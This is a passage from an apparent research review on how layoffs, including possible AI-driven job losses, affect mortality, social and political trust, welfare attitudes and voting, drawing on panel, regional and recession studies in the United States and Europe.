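European results are less consistent than American ones. Sullivan and von Wachter's review includes a Swedish study that found more deaths among men for up to four years after closures, and a Finnish study that found no increase. It also includes an Austrian study that found worse mental health among men, and a Danish study that found no such harm. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that European workers usually lose less income after a layoff. That fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because many other differences between the countries could matter.

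### Robots, car plants and drug deaths

The evidence closest to AI concerns industrial robots. In *Death by Robots*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) compared American areas where factories adopted many robots between 1993 and 2007 with areas where they adopted few. Because a struggling area might both automate more and have sicker residents, they relied on differences in robot use that local conditions could not have caused. According to Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, automation raised mortality among men and women aged 45–54, with increases in deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease.

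*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (2020), by Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, covers 112 manufacturing counties from 1999 to 2016. A car assembly plant closed in the local labour market of 29 of these counties, while the plants stayed open in the other 83. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdose were 85% higher than expected. White men aged 18 to 34 had the highest rate. Closures had no statistically significant effect in counties that did not depend on manufacturing, which suggests that a closure does most harm where people had counted on that kind of work.

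Both studies compare places, so they cannot show whether the people who died had lost their jobs. The car plants also closed during the US opioid epidemic, and the same layoffs would presumably cause fewer overdoses where opioids were harder to get. AI may not produce a comparable event, because an assembly plant closes on a known date in a known town, while a fall in hiring across thousands of offices has no single date or place.

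### Why fewer people died in the Great Recession

If losing a job raises the risk of death, deaths should have risen in the recession after 2007, when the United States lost more jobs than in any downturn since the 1930s. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) polled more than 300 experts for *Lives versus Livelihoods*. Half predicted that the recession had raised mortality, and 27% predicted that it had lowered it.

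The Great Recession lowered the death rate. Finkelstein and colleagues compared 741 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by how much unemployment rose in each between 2007 and 2009. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which implies an annual death rate 2.3% lower. The effect lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less certain. Only people with no education beyond high school benefited, and about three quarters of the deaths averted were among people aged 65 and over.

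People may have left the worst-hit areas, which would make deaths there look rarer. Finkelstein and colleagues checked this with the records of older Americans in Medicare, the public insurance programme, by accounting for where each person lived in 2003. The estimated fall in deaths shrank from 0.51% to 0.37% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Cancer deaths did not change, which also counts against the idea that the researchers had miscounted the population.

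Cleaner air seems to be an important reason for the fall in mortality. Pollution fell most where the economy shrank most, and this could explain at least a fifth of the fall in mortality and possibly all of it. The doctor in Marienthal had noticed something similar on a small scale. Finkelstein and colleagues found little evidence for Sullivan and von Wachter's suggestion that workers in a recession have more time for healthy habits.

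Both results can be true because displaced workers are a small, fairly young group and most people who die are old. Suppose a region has a million people and 8,000 deaths in a normal year. A recession displaces 20,000 workers, whose normal death rate is 4 in 1,000, and raises that rate by 75%, the middle of Sullivan and von Wachter's range. That means 60 more deaths among them, but total deaths in the region still fall by 2.3%. The population figures are invented but realistic.

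| Group | People | Deaths in a normal year | Change in the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 20,000 | 80 | +60 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 7,920 | −244 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | −184 |

A fall of about 3% in mortality among everyone else outweighs a very large rise among displaced workers. The change in a country's average mortality during a recession is therefore a poor guide to how a layoff affects the person who loses the job, and vice versa.

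This arithmetic does not resolve the disagreement between studies over suicide and drug deaths. After the Great Recession, areas with larger rises in unemployment had fewer "deaths of despair" (from suicide, liver disease and drug poisoning) in 2010–2016. Robots, car-plant closures and, in studies that Finkelstein and colleagues cite, competition from Chinese imports were associated with more such deaths. One explanation is that these deaths follow long decline rather than a sudden fall in income. But total mortality seems to have fallen in both slow- and fast-recovering areas, so the length of a slump cannot fully explain the difference. The recession study also compares places, so it misses anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a general loss of morale.

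AI's effects on health would probably resemble those of the robots more than those of the recession. In the future that Andrew Hall describes, output grows while jobs disappear. Factories and traffic would not slow down, so the air would get no cleaner, and the power stations that supply data centres could make it dirtier. Displaced workers would then be harmed without any offsetting benefit to everyone else. The effect on young people is also a concern, because AI seems to be affecting new workers' prospects first. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), cited by Finkelstein and colleagues, found that people who entered the labour market during a recession had higher death rates later in life.

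### From health to trust

None of these studies has data on both health and trust for the same people. Sullivan and von Wachter used administrative records, which don't include people's opinions. Jahoda and colleagues came closest by recording children's health, adults' morale and party membership in one village. But they did not ask whether people trusted the government, the courts or each other.

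Distress could lower trust by making people withdraw, as the men in Marienthal did. It could also make them judge everything more harshly, including institutions that had nothing to do with the layoff. In either case, workers could lose trust without blaming anyone. Illness may instead raise trust if it brings a worker into contact with a public service that helps. The health studies cannot show which of these happens, but they show that job loss can do serious and lasting damage whether or not the worker blames anyone.

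If layoffs reduce trust by harming health, trust should fall most in the first years after a layoff, when excess deaths are highest, and recover only partly. Workers who lose a job but stay in good mental health should lose little trust. If layoffs reduce trust because workers blame the government, healthy workers who hold it responsible should lose as much trust as distressed ones. Researchers could test these predictions with household panels, such as the Swiss one used by Devine and Valgarðsson, which ask the same people about health, work and trust over time.

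Any such test must account for people who stop answering. The poorest families in Marienthal did not bring their children to the medical examinations, and most of the adolescents avoided the researchers altogether, even when the team offered a sports doctor and a gym course. If the people most harmed by a layoff also drop out of surveys, panel studies will underestimate how much layoffs reduce trust.

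## Following workers after a layoff: effects on political trust and voting

Surveys across the rich democracies show that unemployed people trust political institutions less than employed people do, but losing a job does not seem to be the main cause. When researchers question the same people before and after they become unemployed, they mostly find that trust in government hardly changes.

### The gap between unemployed and employed people

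*Unemployment and political trust across 24 Western democracies* (Giustozzi and Gangl, 2021) combined surveys of 188,497 working-age people in the United States and 23 European countries between 2002 and 2017. It measured whether people had at least some trust in their national parliament, which in Europe meant a score of at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Unemployed people were 7 percentage points less likely to have some trust than employed people of the same age, sex and education who had not recently been out of work. People who had been unemployed in the previous five years (ten in the United States) but had since found a job were still 5 points less likely.

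Giustozzi and Gangl found that the gap was larger in countries where the state replaces more of a worker's lost income, the opposite of what one would expect. They measured generosity by the share of former take-home pay that people receive after a year out of work, counting all benefits. The gap was three times as large in the most generous countries, such as Norway, as in the least generous, such as Greece.

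They explain this paradox by suggesting that unemployment harms people in two ways. It leaves them short of money, which generous benefits relieve, and it lowers their standing, which benefits may not restore. Benefit offices that check up on claimants may add to the stigma. Where citizens regard unemployment as the state's responsibility, they also expect more from the state and have more reason to feel let down by it than where they regard a lost job as their own affair. This is close to the blame theory, since unemployment would damage political trust most where people think the government should have done something.

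Giustozzi and Gangl tested their explanation by controlling for household income and how well people felt they could manage on it. The average gap shrank from 7 points to 3. These factors explained the whole gap in the least generous countries, but part of it remained in the more generous ones, and that part grew with generosity. This fits their explanation, but no survey question measured loss of standing directly, so another difference between countries could be responsible. For example, people in some countries may have less trust to lose. Fewer than a quarter of Bulgarians had some trust in their parliament, compared with almost 90% of Danes.

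Overall trust was higher in the more generous countries, so the paradox does not mean that generous benefits reduce trust. Kumlin (2010), in *Dissatisfied Democrats, Policy Feedback, and European Welfare States, 1976-2001*, also found that the generosity of unemployment benefits helps explain changes in satisfaction with democracy within a country over time, while the generosity of pensions and sick pay does not. A government that promises to protect workers from AI automation, and then doesn't, may lose more trust among displaced workers than one that promised nothing, because it raised their expectations.

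### The same people before and after

*Unemployment, Trust in Government, and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Bauer, 2018) uses two panel studies, one Swiss and one Dutch, that repeatedly interview the same people and ask them to rate their trust in government from 0 to 10. Bauer also tested the method on life satisfaction, which was already known to fall with unemployment. If the method could not detect that fall, it would be no use for detecting a fall in trust.

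In a student project, *GOV 1006*, Quinton (2020) re-ran Bauer's analysis and reproduced nearly all of it. The table compares the gap between unemployed and employed people with the change in the same person after they become unemployed. Neither figure is adjusted for age, education or party membership.

| Outcome, in points on a 0–10 scale | Gap between people | Change in the same person |
|---|---|---|
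| Trust in government, Switzerland | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Trust in government, Netherlands | −0.66 | −0.30 |
| Satisfaction with democracy, Switzerland | −0.34 | −0.04 |
| Satisfaction with democracy, Netherlands | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| Life satisfaction, Switzerland | −1.02 | −0.47 |
| Life satisfaction, Netherlands | −0.85 | −0.43 |

Life satisfaction fell by almost half a point in both countries, so the method can detect effects. Trust in government barely changed in Switzerland. In the Netherlands it fell by a statistically significant 0.30, but the estimate shrinks to 0.17 after adjustment and to 0.13 in a stricter version of the model, where it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Bauer concluded that the effects on trust and on satisfaction with democracy "seem mostly absent or negligible in size".

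Devine and Valgarðsson reached a similar conclusion using six panels from the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland between 1965 and 2020. In the three panels that asked about trust most often, they separated lasting differences between people from changes in each person's life. In Britain, becoming unemployed lowered trust in members of parliament by about 5%, or roughly 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The effects of other changes, such as getting a degree or a higher income, were also small or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

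Dutch voters whose preferred party left the government lost about one point of trust on a 0–10 scale, more than three times Bauer's largest estimate for the effect of unemployment. The gap between them and supporters of the winning parties closed after about a year.

Both studies rely heavily on the same Swiss and Dutch panels, so they are not independent. Neither includes a country where unemployment reached the levels seen in Greece or Spain after 2008.

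### Why the methods disagree

People who lose their jobs may have trusted the government less than others even before the layoff. In Quinton's figures, better-educated people trusted government more in both countries, and people with little education are more likely to become unemployed. Poor health or a hard childhood could also both lower trust and make job loss more likely. Researchers who interview each person only once cannot separate these earlier differences from the effect of the layoff.

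The Swiss figures show how much this could matter. Suppose people who later lose their jobs start with an average trust of 5.17, compared with 5.50 for everyone else, and fall to 5.10 once unemployed. A survey taken then would find a gap of 0.40, but job loss would have caused only 0.07 of it.

Giustozzi and Gangl, whose surveys questioned new people each time, acknowledge this limit. They reply that few people choose to be unemployed, especially in a major recession. They also point out that a single survey mostly reaches people who have been out of work for a long time, since someone unemployed for only six weeks is unlikely to be interviewed in that period. They therefore do not argue that every spell of unemployment lowers trust. The trust gap they found may reflect long periods of hardship, while panels also include many short spells.

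Panel studies, by contrast, can understate lasting damage. They usually compare a person's trust while unemployed with that person's average trust in all the years with a job, including the years after finding a new one. If a worker's trust is 5.5 for three years, drops to 5.1 after a layoff, and stays there through one year of unemployment and four years in a new job, the average for the seven working years is about 5.27. The panel would then show an effect of −0.17, when the true effect is −0.40. The 5-point gap among people who had found work again could reflect such lasting damage, but it could also reflect a lifelong difference between people.

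Panel surveys also include few unemployed people. The Swiss data had only about 100 in a typical year, compared with more than 4,000 people with jobs. As in Marienthal, the people in the worst trouble may be the ones who stop answering.

On balance, the panels are better evidence for the effect of an ordinary layoff, because they rule out the most obvious rival explanation, that people who lose their jobs already had less political trust. Most of the gap in the surveys probably existed before the job loss. The layoff itself likely causes a small fall in trust, perhaps between zero and 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and possibly more for people who stay unemployed for years.

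### Social trust falls more clearly

Trust in other people seems to fall more reliably after a layoff. In *Lost job, lost trust?*, Friehe and Marcus (2021) followed people in the German Socio-Economic Panel over five-year intervals and found that involuntary job loss reduced social trust by about 9% of a standard deviation. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Jahoda's theory of isolation predicts this pattern of falling social trust and little change in political trust. The support is weaker because the two results come from different people. Friehe and Marcus studied social trust in Germany, while the clearest null results for political trust come from Switzerland.

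A layoff can affect political trust when the government is responsible for it. *Trust we lost* (Kellermann, 2024) found lower trust and less political interest among East Germans who lost their jobs while a state agency was privatising their employers.

### Protection matters more than the job loss itself

In *Downbound Spiral?*, Haugsgjerd and Kumlin (2019) studied an economic change in Norway that many people saw coming but few had yet suffered. They surveyed 5,420 people in the spring and summer of 2014 and 2,847 of them again a year later. In between, the price of oil fell from about $100 a barrel to below $50, and Norwegians began to worry about jobs and whether they could still afford their welfare state.

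Becoming unemployed had no significant effect on trust in parliament and parties, but this is weak evidence because only about 2% of respondents were unemployed in either year. Opinions of public services had a clearer effect. People who became less satisfied with schools and hospitals, with a wider set of 13 services, or with how fairly the welfare offices had treated them also lost political trust. People who were dissatisfied at the start tended to lose more trust over the following year.

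The effect also ran the other way. People with low trust in 2014 became more dissatisfied with public services by 2015, regardless of their earlier opinion of those services. Haugsgjerd and Kumlin describe this as a possible downward spiral, in which poor protection creates distrust, which makes people judge the next policy more harshly. With only two interviews per person, they could not tell how long such a spiral lasts. If it exists, a government that responds badly to early AI layoffs would find it harder to get credit for a better response later.

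Wroe (2014), in *Political Trust and Job Insecurity in 18 European Polities*, found that people who felt insecure in their jobs had less trust in politicians, parties and institutions and were less satisfied with democracy, especially if they also thought the economy was doing badly. Wroe suggests that workers see themselves as having a kind of contract with the state, giving it their trust and expecting secure employment in return. On this view, the fear of losing a job would be enough to break the contract and lower trust, even without a layoff.

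However, Wroe's surveys questioned different people at two points in time, so they cannot show whether fear or distrust comes first. In Norway distrust came first, as people with low trust in 2014 became more worried about their own finances and prospects, while people who were worried in 2014 did not go on to lose trust. If that holds for AI, surveys may find fear of automation and distrust of government in the same people more because distrustful people tend to worry than because AI has lowered their trust. The worries in the Norwegian study also included illness and divorce, so a specific and well-founded fear of being replaced might still have a different effect.

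### Support for welfare after a job loss

Job loss changes opinions about welfare far more than it changes trust. For *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, Margalit (2013) surveyed the same Americans four times between July 2007 and March 2011. Those who lost a job became 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support greater welfare spending. Laid-off Republicans and independents changed their views much more than laid-off Democrats, and not only because Democrats already supported such spending. Losing income without losing a job had much less effect.

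Most of the increase in job losers' support for welfare disappeared when they found work again, especially among those on the right. Margalit concludes that they were responding to an immediate need and had not adopted a new political outlook. Over the same four years, support for helping the poor and unemployed fell among the general public, most of whom kept their jobs. The decline extended to Democrats and may have been due to worry about government debt.

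Dutch evidence differs on how long the change lasts. Naumann, Buss and Bähr (2016), in *How Unemployment Experience Affects Support for the Welfare State*, followed people from 2008 to 2013 and found that support for unemployment benefits rose after a job loss and stayed higher after people found new work. The reason for the difference is unclear. Dutch workers may have learned something lasting about the value of their more generous benefits, or questions about unemployment benefits may measure something that questions about general welfare spending do not. Patrick Sachweh found that the trigger also varies by country. In Britain, people who had lost their own jobs wanted more public welfare, while in Sweden, people whose acquaintances had lost jobs did. Germany showed no clear pattern.

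In both the American and the Dutch study, the change was narrow. Laid-off Americans did not change their views on global warming or cultural values, and laid-off Dutch workers did not change theirs on pensions or health care. This is evidence against both the expectation that displaced workers will turn against AI safety measures and the hope that they will come to support them. The findings suggest that someone who loses a job to AI will want better unemployment benefits but may think about AI testing or incident reporting much as before. AI layoffs could be an exception, because the rules would govern the same technology that caused the job losses, whereas the laid-off Americans had not lost their jobs to global warming.

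### What small effects imply about a large shock

Panel studies are good at measuring how a layoff affects workers relative to employed people at the time. They are poorly suited to detecting a loss of trust that affects everyone at once, because the employed people would have lost trust too.

Giustozzi and Gangl's results suggest that this shared loss could be much larger. Each additional percentage point of national unemployment went with a 1.8-point fall in the probability that a person had some trust in parliament, whatever their own employment status. A five-point rise in unemployment would therefore go with a fall of about 9 points across the working-age population. If an extra 5% of people became unemployed and each was 7 points less likely to trust parliament, the personal effect would lower the average by only another 0.35 points.

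This comparison should not be taken too literally. In many European countries, the years of high unemployment were also years of bank rescues and spending cuts, which may have done much of the damage to trust. But the pattern also appears outside Europe. Otrachshenko and Popova (2025) used data on more than two million people in 148 countries from 2006 to 2023 and found that high unemployment went with lower confidence in national governments, a link up to eight times stronger than the one for inflation. The effect can be mild in a country that escaped the worst, such as Switzerland, where average trust fell from 5.67 in 2008 to 5.40 in 2009 and was back at 5.76 by 2011 (Devine and Valgarðsson).

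As unemployment spreads, the gap in political trust between people with and without jobs may narrow even while overall trust falls. Azzollini, Şanlitürk and colleagues (2025), in *At which level does unemployment affect political trust?*, found that being unemployed is associated with a larger loss of political trust where regional unemployment is usually low than where it is usually high, which suggests that people get used to high unemployment. The first workers displaced by AI in a healthy labour market might therefore lose more trust than those displaced later.

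How long people stay out of work could also matter. Most people in these panels who lost a job could expect to find a similar one. Workers whose occupation has disappeared might not, and without a new job, the change in attitudes that Margalit observed might persist. The panels don't show what happens to political trust when a large group of people expects never to return to its old work.

If AI mainly drives people out of the labour force, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect, the survey evidence is less alarming. People who were neither working nor looking for work were only about 2 points less likely to trust parliament than employed people, and the difference disappeared after accounting for their finances. But that group includes many students and stay-at-home parents, who had not been pushed out of a career.

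### Young people and first jobs

Averages across all ages may hide a stronger reaction among young people. In *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, a 2025 preprint, Jan Mewes and Alexander Saaranen used the Swiss panel from 2002 to 2023 and found that unemployment early in life lowers social trust for a long time, more so for people who were unemployed more often or for longer. Unemployment in mid-life had no lasting effect. This does not obviously conflict with Friehe and Marcus's German result, since their 9% is an average for job losers in general.

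*Trust in Time* (Saaranen, 2025) uses the same panel, which interviews people from the age of 14. It found that social trust falls in the early teens and never fully returns to its earlier level. An unusually large share of people lost social trust in the spring of 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but most soon recovered it. Adults may have a personal baseline that they return to even after a nationwide shock, while young people are still forming theirs.

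The evidence on political attitudes is similar, although it does not measure trust. In *Off to a Bad Start* (2017), Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff used German panel data to show that unemployment in early adulthood slows the normal growth of interest in politics, and that people who experienced it are less interested and participate less in the long term. Unemployment later in life had no such effect. Using British panel data from 1991 to 2020, Leo Azzollini found that people who had been unemployed were less likely to vote. Job loss can also change which party people prefer, as *Company closures and the erosion of the political centre* (Braakmann, 2018) found among German men whose firms had closed.

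Political trust is also less settled in youth. Devine and Valgarðsson studied an American panel first interviewed in 1965, at about age 18, and found that its members' trust changed far more over the next 17 years than between the ages of 35 and 50. They therefore think long declines in a country's trust come mainly from new generations replacing older ones rather than from adults changing their minds.

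So far, AI seems to have most affected the jobs of workers aged 22 to 25, the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment. An average effect across all job losers could therefore understate how much trust people lose when AI displaces them. In a hypothetical panel, a fifth of the job losers are under 25 and lose a third of a standard deviation of social trust, while the rest lose none. The average loss is about 0.07 standard deviations, which looks negligible. If nearly everyone affected by AI were under 25, their average loss would be about 0.33 standard deviations.

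One reason for caution about this argument is that researchers have found lasting effects of youth unemployment on social trust and political interest, but nobody has shown that it permanently lowers trust in government. In the Swiss panel, trust changed most among people first interviewed before the age of 16, so graduates in their early twenties may already be past the most sensitive years. Graduates who take a worse job or go back to university would also not count as unemployed in most of this research, though a slow start might still have a lasting effect on them.

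If the effect exists, it would be hard to see at first. Young people are a small part of the electorate, and those who lose interest in politics will be less likely to vote, protest or answer a pollster. National trust figures could look stable for years while a generation that trusts other people less and is less interested in who governs AI became a larger share of adults.

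## Comparing regions with heavy and light job losses

Comparing whole regions can capture the shared loss of trust that panel studies miss, because a region's average includes everyone who lives there. In Europe after 2008, political trust fell more in regions where unemployment rose more.

### How a regional comparison works

A badly governed region may lose more jobs, and its residents may trust their politicians less, even if layoffs have no effect on trust. Regional studies of trust therefore use job losses that local conditions could not have caused, as does the research on robots and death rates. Researchers estimate these losses by combining a region's mix of industries before the shock with what later happened to those industries in other places. Economists call this a *shift-share* design.

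Suppose cheap imports eliminate 30% of clothing jobs in other rich countries and leave other industries alone. Two regions then differ only in how much clothing they used to make:

| | Region A | Region B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in clothing factories before the shock | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Predicted loss of all jobs (share × 30%) | 6% | 1.2% | 4.8 points |
| Fall in trust in parliament (0–100 scale) | 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 points |

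Region A had 4.8 more points of job loss and lost 2.4 more points of trust, so each point of job loss lowered trust by about half a point. Researchers can use the same method for robots by replacing imports with the number of robots each industry installed abroad.

The method works only if a region's old industries predict its actual job losses, which researchers can check, and if, without the imports, clothing regions would have followed the same path as other regions. Nobody can check the second condition directly. If clothing towns were also losing young people or bus services, some of the fall in trust would have happened anyway.

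### Trust in parliaments, courts and police after 2008

Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, used construction's share of each regional economy before the financial crisis to predict job losses. Construction had boomed in some regions before the crisis and collapsed afterwards. For each extra percentage point of construction's share, unemployment later rose by an extra 0.67 points.

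The data on trust come from the European Social Survey, which interviews about 2,000 people per country every two years. The answers from 2002 to 2014 were averaged within about 180 regions of 24 countries. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, and in Spain from 8% to 26%.

The table gives the change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each extra percentage point of regional unemployment. The first column uses all changes in unemployment, and the second uses only the part that construction predicts. Both allow for different trends in northern, southern, central and eastern Europe. An asterisk marks results that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

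| Trust in | All changes in unemployment | Changes predicted by construction |
|---|---|---|
| National parliament | −0.30* | −0.73* |
| Politicians | −0.30* | −0.60* |
| European Parliament | −0.06 | −0.81* |
| Legal system | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Police | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| United Nations | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Other people | −0.11 | −0.16 |

By the construction-based estimate, a five-point rise in unemployment lowers trust in the national parliament by about 3.7 points, a third of the typical difference between regions. Satisfaction with democracy fell more, by 1.2 points for each one-point rise in unemployment. The result for the European Parliament is less certain because it appears only in the second column. An article on the economics site VoxEU reports that in the countries the crisis hit hardest, trust fell more in domestic parliaments than in the European one.

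Trust in the police and the United Nations hardly changed as unemployment rose, so Algan and colleagues think people blamed national and European politicians. If unemployment had simply made people gloomy, trust in every institution should have fallen. This is some of the best evidence that blame matters, though it is indirect, because the survey did not ask whom people held responsible. But when the analysis does not allow for different trends across Europe, trust in the courts also fell clearly as unemployment rose, even though judges do not run the economy. And when Algan and colleagues compared 2008 directly with 2014, trust in the United Nations fell too, by about half as much as trust in national parliaments.

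The European Parliament has limited power over jobs, but it may have lost as much trust as national parliaments did. If so, having little power over jobs does not protect an institution that the public associates with the crisis. The UK's AI Security Institute or the European Commission's AI Office could lose trust in the same way if people came to see them as part of the government that let AI take their jobs. They might avoid this loss, as the police did, if people saw them as technical bodies.

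### Which people lost trust

Algan and colleagues also analysed about 100,000 individual answers, adjusting for each person's age, education and occupation. For each percentage-point rise in regional unemployment, trust in the national parliament fell by 0.93 points among people aged 60 and over, 0.86 among those aged 31 to 59, and 0.56 among those aged 30 and under, even though young Europeans lost the most work.

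Algan and colleagues suggest that older people hold more traditional values and react more strongly to economic change. Older people may also have expected more from the state. Giustozzi and Gangl use higher expectations to explain why unemployment damages political trust more in generous welfare states. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that AI's effect on young workers will make the young the first to lose political trust.

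In the financial crisis, graduates lost almost as much trust in parliament as everyone else, 0.79 points against 0.84. This matters for AI because language models threaten graduates' office work more than earlier machines did. Trust in other people fell by 0.36 points among people who had not attended college, but the 0.11-point fall among those who had is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If graduates reacted to AI layoffs as they did to the financial crisis, they would lose trust in parliament but not in other people.

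### Weaknesses of the European estimates

Unemployment varied mostly between countries, such as Spain and Germany, rather than between regions of the same country. When Algan and colleagues compared regions only with others in the same country, the estimates became noisy and much smaller. The study is therefore partly a comparison of countries, and those with the worst unemployment also had bank rescues and spending cuts, which could also have affected trust. The survey also lacks the latest rounds from Greece and Italy, two of the countries that suffered most.

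The construction industry may affect politics in other ways, because it depends on government permits, which could encourage corruption, and employs many immigrants. Algan and colleagues found no link between a region's construction share and how corrupt people thought their country was. Adjusting for education or net migration barely changed the results for votes. The economists Susan Collins and Francesco Giavazzi, who commented on the paper, were not fully satisfied, because the migration figures seem to include people moving within a country as well as immigrants from poorer countries.

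The same method gives a result that is hard to believe for Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Each extra point of unemployment predicted from construction went with an extra 12 to 17 points for Leave. Unemployment had risen by about two points in the average district, so, taken literally, the estimates imply that Leave would have won only 17–28% of the vote without that rise, instead of the 52% it won. Construction districts probably differed from others in ways that also made people vote Leave, and similar differences could inflate the estimates for trust.

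I would treat 0.73 points as nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. The 0.30 from the simpler comparison may be closer to the truth, but it could be too low, because errors in regional unemployment figures tend to shrink such estimates.

### Imports, robots and layoff notices

Research on votes covers more kinds of job loss, including two that resemble AI more closely than a property crash does.

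Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how Chinese imports affected American elections between 2000 and 2016. They measured exposure using only the import growth that local conditions in the United States could not explain. More exposed counties moved toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, those where ethnic minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat, and moderate Democrats lost in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

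So the same economic shock pushed different places in opposite directions. If AI layoffs did this, some members of Congress might want to tax and restrict AI companies, while others might want to protect workers by other means, such as limiting trade or immigration. Agreement on safety measures could become harder even if voters everywhere were angry about AI.

Industrial robots are a closer precedent, because machines replace workers within the same country. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. For each voter, they estimated which jobs a similar person would probably have held before robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They used past jobs because workers who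 had already lost a job to a robot, and were now unemployed or working in a warehouse, would otherwise look unaffected.

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. If robots cause some of the fear of losing status, adjusting for that fear may understate their effect.

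Sirus Dehdari's *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties* uses the notices that Swedish employers file when they plan layoffs. It estimates that the radical-right Sweden Democrats gained 17 to 45 votes for every 100 low-skilled, native-born workers given notice. At the higher figure, nearly half of these workers would have had to switch to the party if nobody else did, so relatives and colleagues probably account for some of the votes.

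The effect was larger where many low-skilled immigrants lived, and smaller where many high-skilled immigrants did. Dehdari attributes this to workers in economic trouble fearing competition for jobs. A worker replaced by a machine may therefore blame immigrants, and voters might never connect job losses from AI with AI or its overseers.

Small increases in unemployment may have little effect on politics. Across Europe, Algan and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about one extra percentage point of votes for anti-establishment parties, or two to four by the construction-based estimate. When they left out the quarter of regions with the largest increases in unemployment, the simpler estimate fell to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the link came mainly from severe slumps.

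### Are votes a measure of trust?

A vote for a radical party is an imperfect sign of lost trust, since the voter may just like the party's policies. Collins and Giavazzi made a related criticism of the European study, that it analysed trust and votes side by side without testing whether people changed their votes because they had lost trust.

An earlier version of the robot research, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that people with more exposure to robots were less satisfied with the government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. These answers are closer to a measure of trust than votes are, and they come from research on automation itself. But satisfaction with the government is mostly specific support, and could recover under a different government.

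In *Economic Losers and Political Winners*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied the rise of the Sweden Democrats after economic changes that made many jobs less secure and held down incomes. The party won more votes in the places that suffered most, and people from the affected groups also became its politicians. Survey data suggest that economic anxiety may have helped the party by weakening trust in institutions and in other people. The researchers do not claim to have shown that these links are causal.

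Job loss can also change votes in ways that do not suggest distrust. Across US counties, large layoffs announced under the WARN Act seem to have moved later elections toward the Democrats by about half a percent of eligible voters and slightly lowered turnout. The shift toward the Democrats could be a vote for better unemployment benefits, like the change Margalit found among laid-off workers.

There is less evidence on trust in companies, even though AI companies help oversee their own technology. When Brookings economists discussed the European paper, Justin Wolfers described work with Betsey Stevenson that compared American states. Trust in bankers, corporate executives and Congress fell when unemployment rose, and trust in big business fell sharply in deep recessions. By contrast, people trusted journalists more in bad times. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes the press will hold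 AI companies to account, though the period included a financial crisis for which bankers were obviously to blame.

### Mobile internet and other rival causes

Fast mobile internet spread through Europe during the same years as the unemployment crisis. Sergei Guriev, who co-wrote the European trust study, later studied this expansion with Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They compared regions by how early they got 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for everyday web use. Their data included Gallup polls of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

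Approval of the government fell as 3G coverage grew, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties were unaffected. Some of the fall in confidence seems to have been well informed, since corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G coverage.

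Mobile internet is a serious rival explanation for the general fall in political trust, but a weaker one for the differences between regions. Algan and colleagues controlled for trends shared by regions within each part of Europe. Mobile internet could explain their result only if it reached regions with collapsing construction industries sooner than it reached others nearby, and there is no obvious reason why it should have.

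Job losses and online media could also reinforce each other. Someone in a region with few layoffs can watch videos about layoffs elsewhere, and a phone makes it easier to find a person or party to blame. *The Political Economy of Populism* (Guriev and Papaioannou, 2020) reviews research on trade, automation, the financial crisis, identity and online media. That range of causes is a reason not to attribute the whole change in trust to unemployment. The causes could be even harder to separate with AI, because the technology that replaces workers also produces and recommends much of what people see online.

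Regions also differ in who stays. Young and educated people often leave places with few jobs, and if they trusted the government more than those who remained, average trust would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues (2022), in *Emigration and Radical Right Populism*, argue that emigration helps explain the rise of radical-right parties. On that view, emigration is one way job loss changes a region's politics, so removing its effect from the estimates entirely would be a mistake.

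Immigration levels are a less convincing alternative explanation. Research on whether immigration increases support for right-wing populists is inconclusive, according to Equitable Growth's *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors in boosting support* (2025). In the European survey, people in regions with rising unemployment became more likely to think immigrants were bad for the economy, but their views on immigrants' contribution to cultural life did not change. Unemployment seems to have shaped views about immigration, at least in part.

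### Why regions show larger effects than individuals

The regional estimates are much larger than the individual ones would suggest. Bauer's largest estimate was that becoming unemployed lowers a person's trust in government by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, or 3 points on a 100-point scale. If unemployment in a region rose by five points and each newly unemployed person lost those 3 points, average trust would fall by 0.15 points (0.05 × 3). For the same rise in unemployment, the construction-based estimate is a fall of 3.65 points in trust in parliament. Even the smaller estimate of 0.30 points per point of unemployment implies a fall of 1.5 points, ten times what the newly unemployed could account for.

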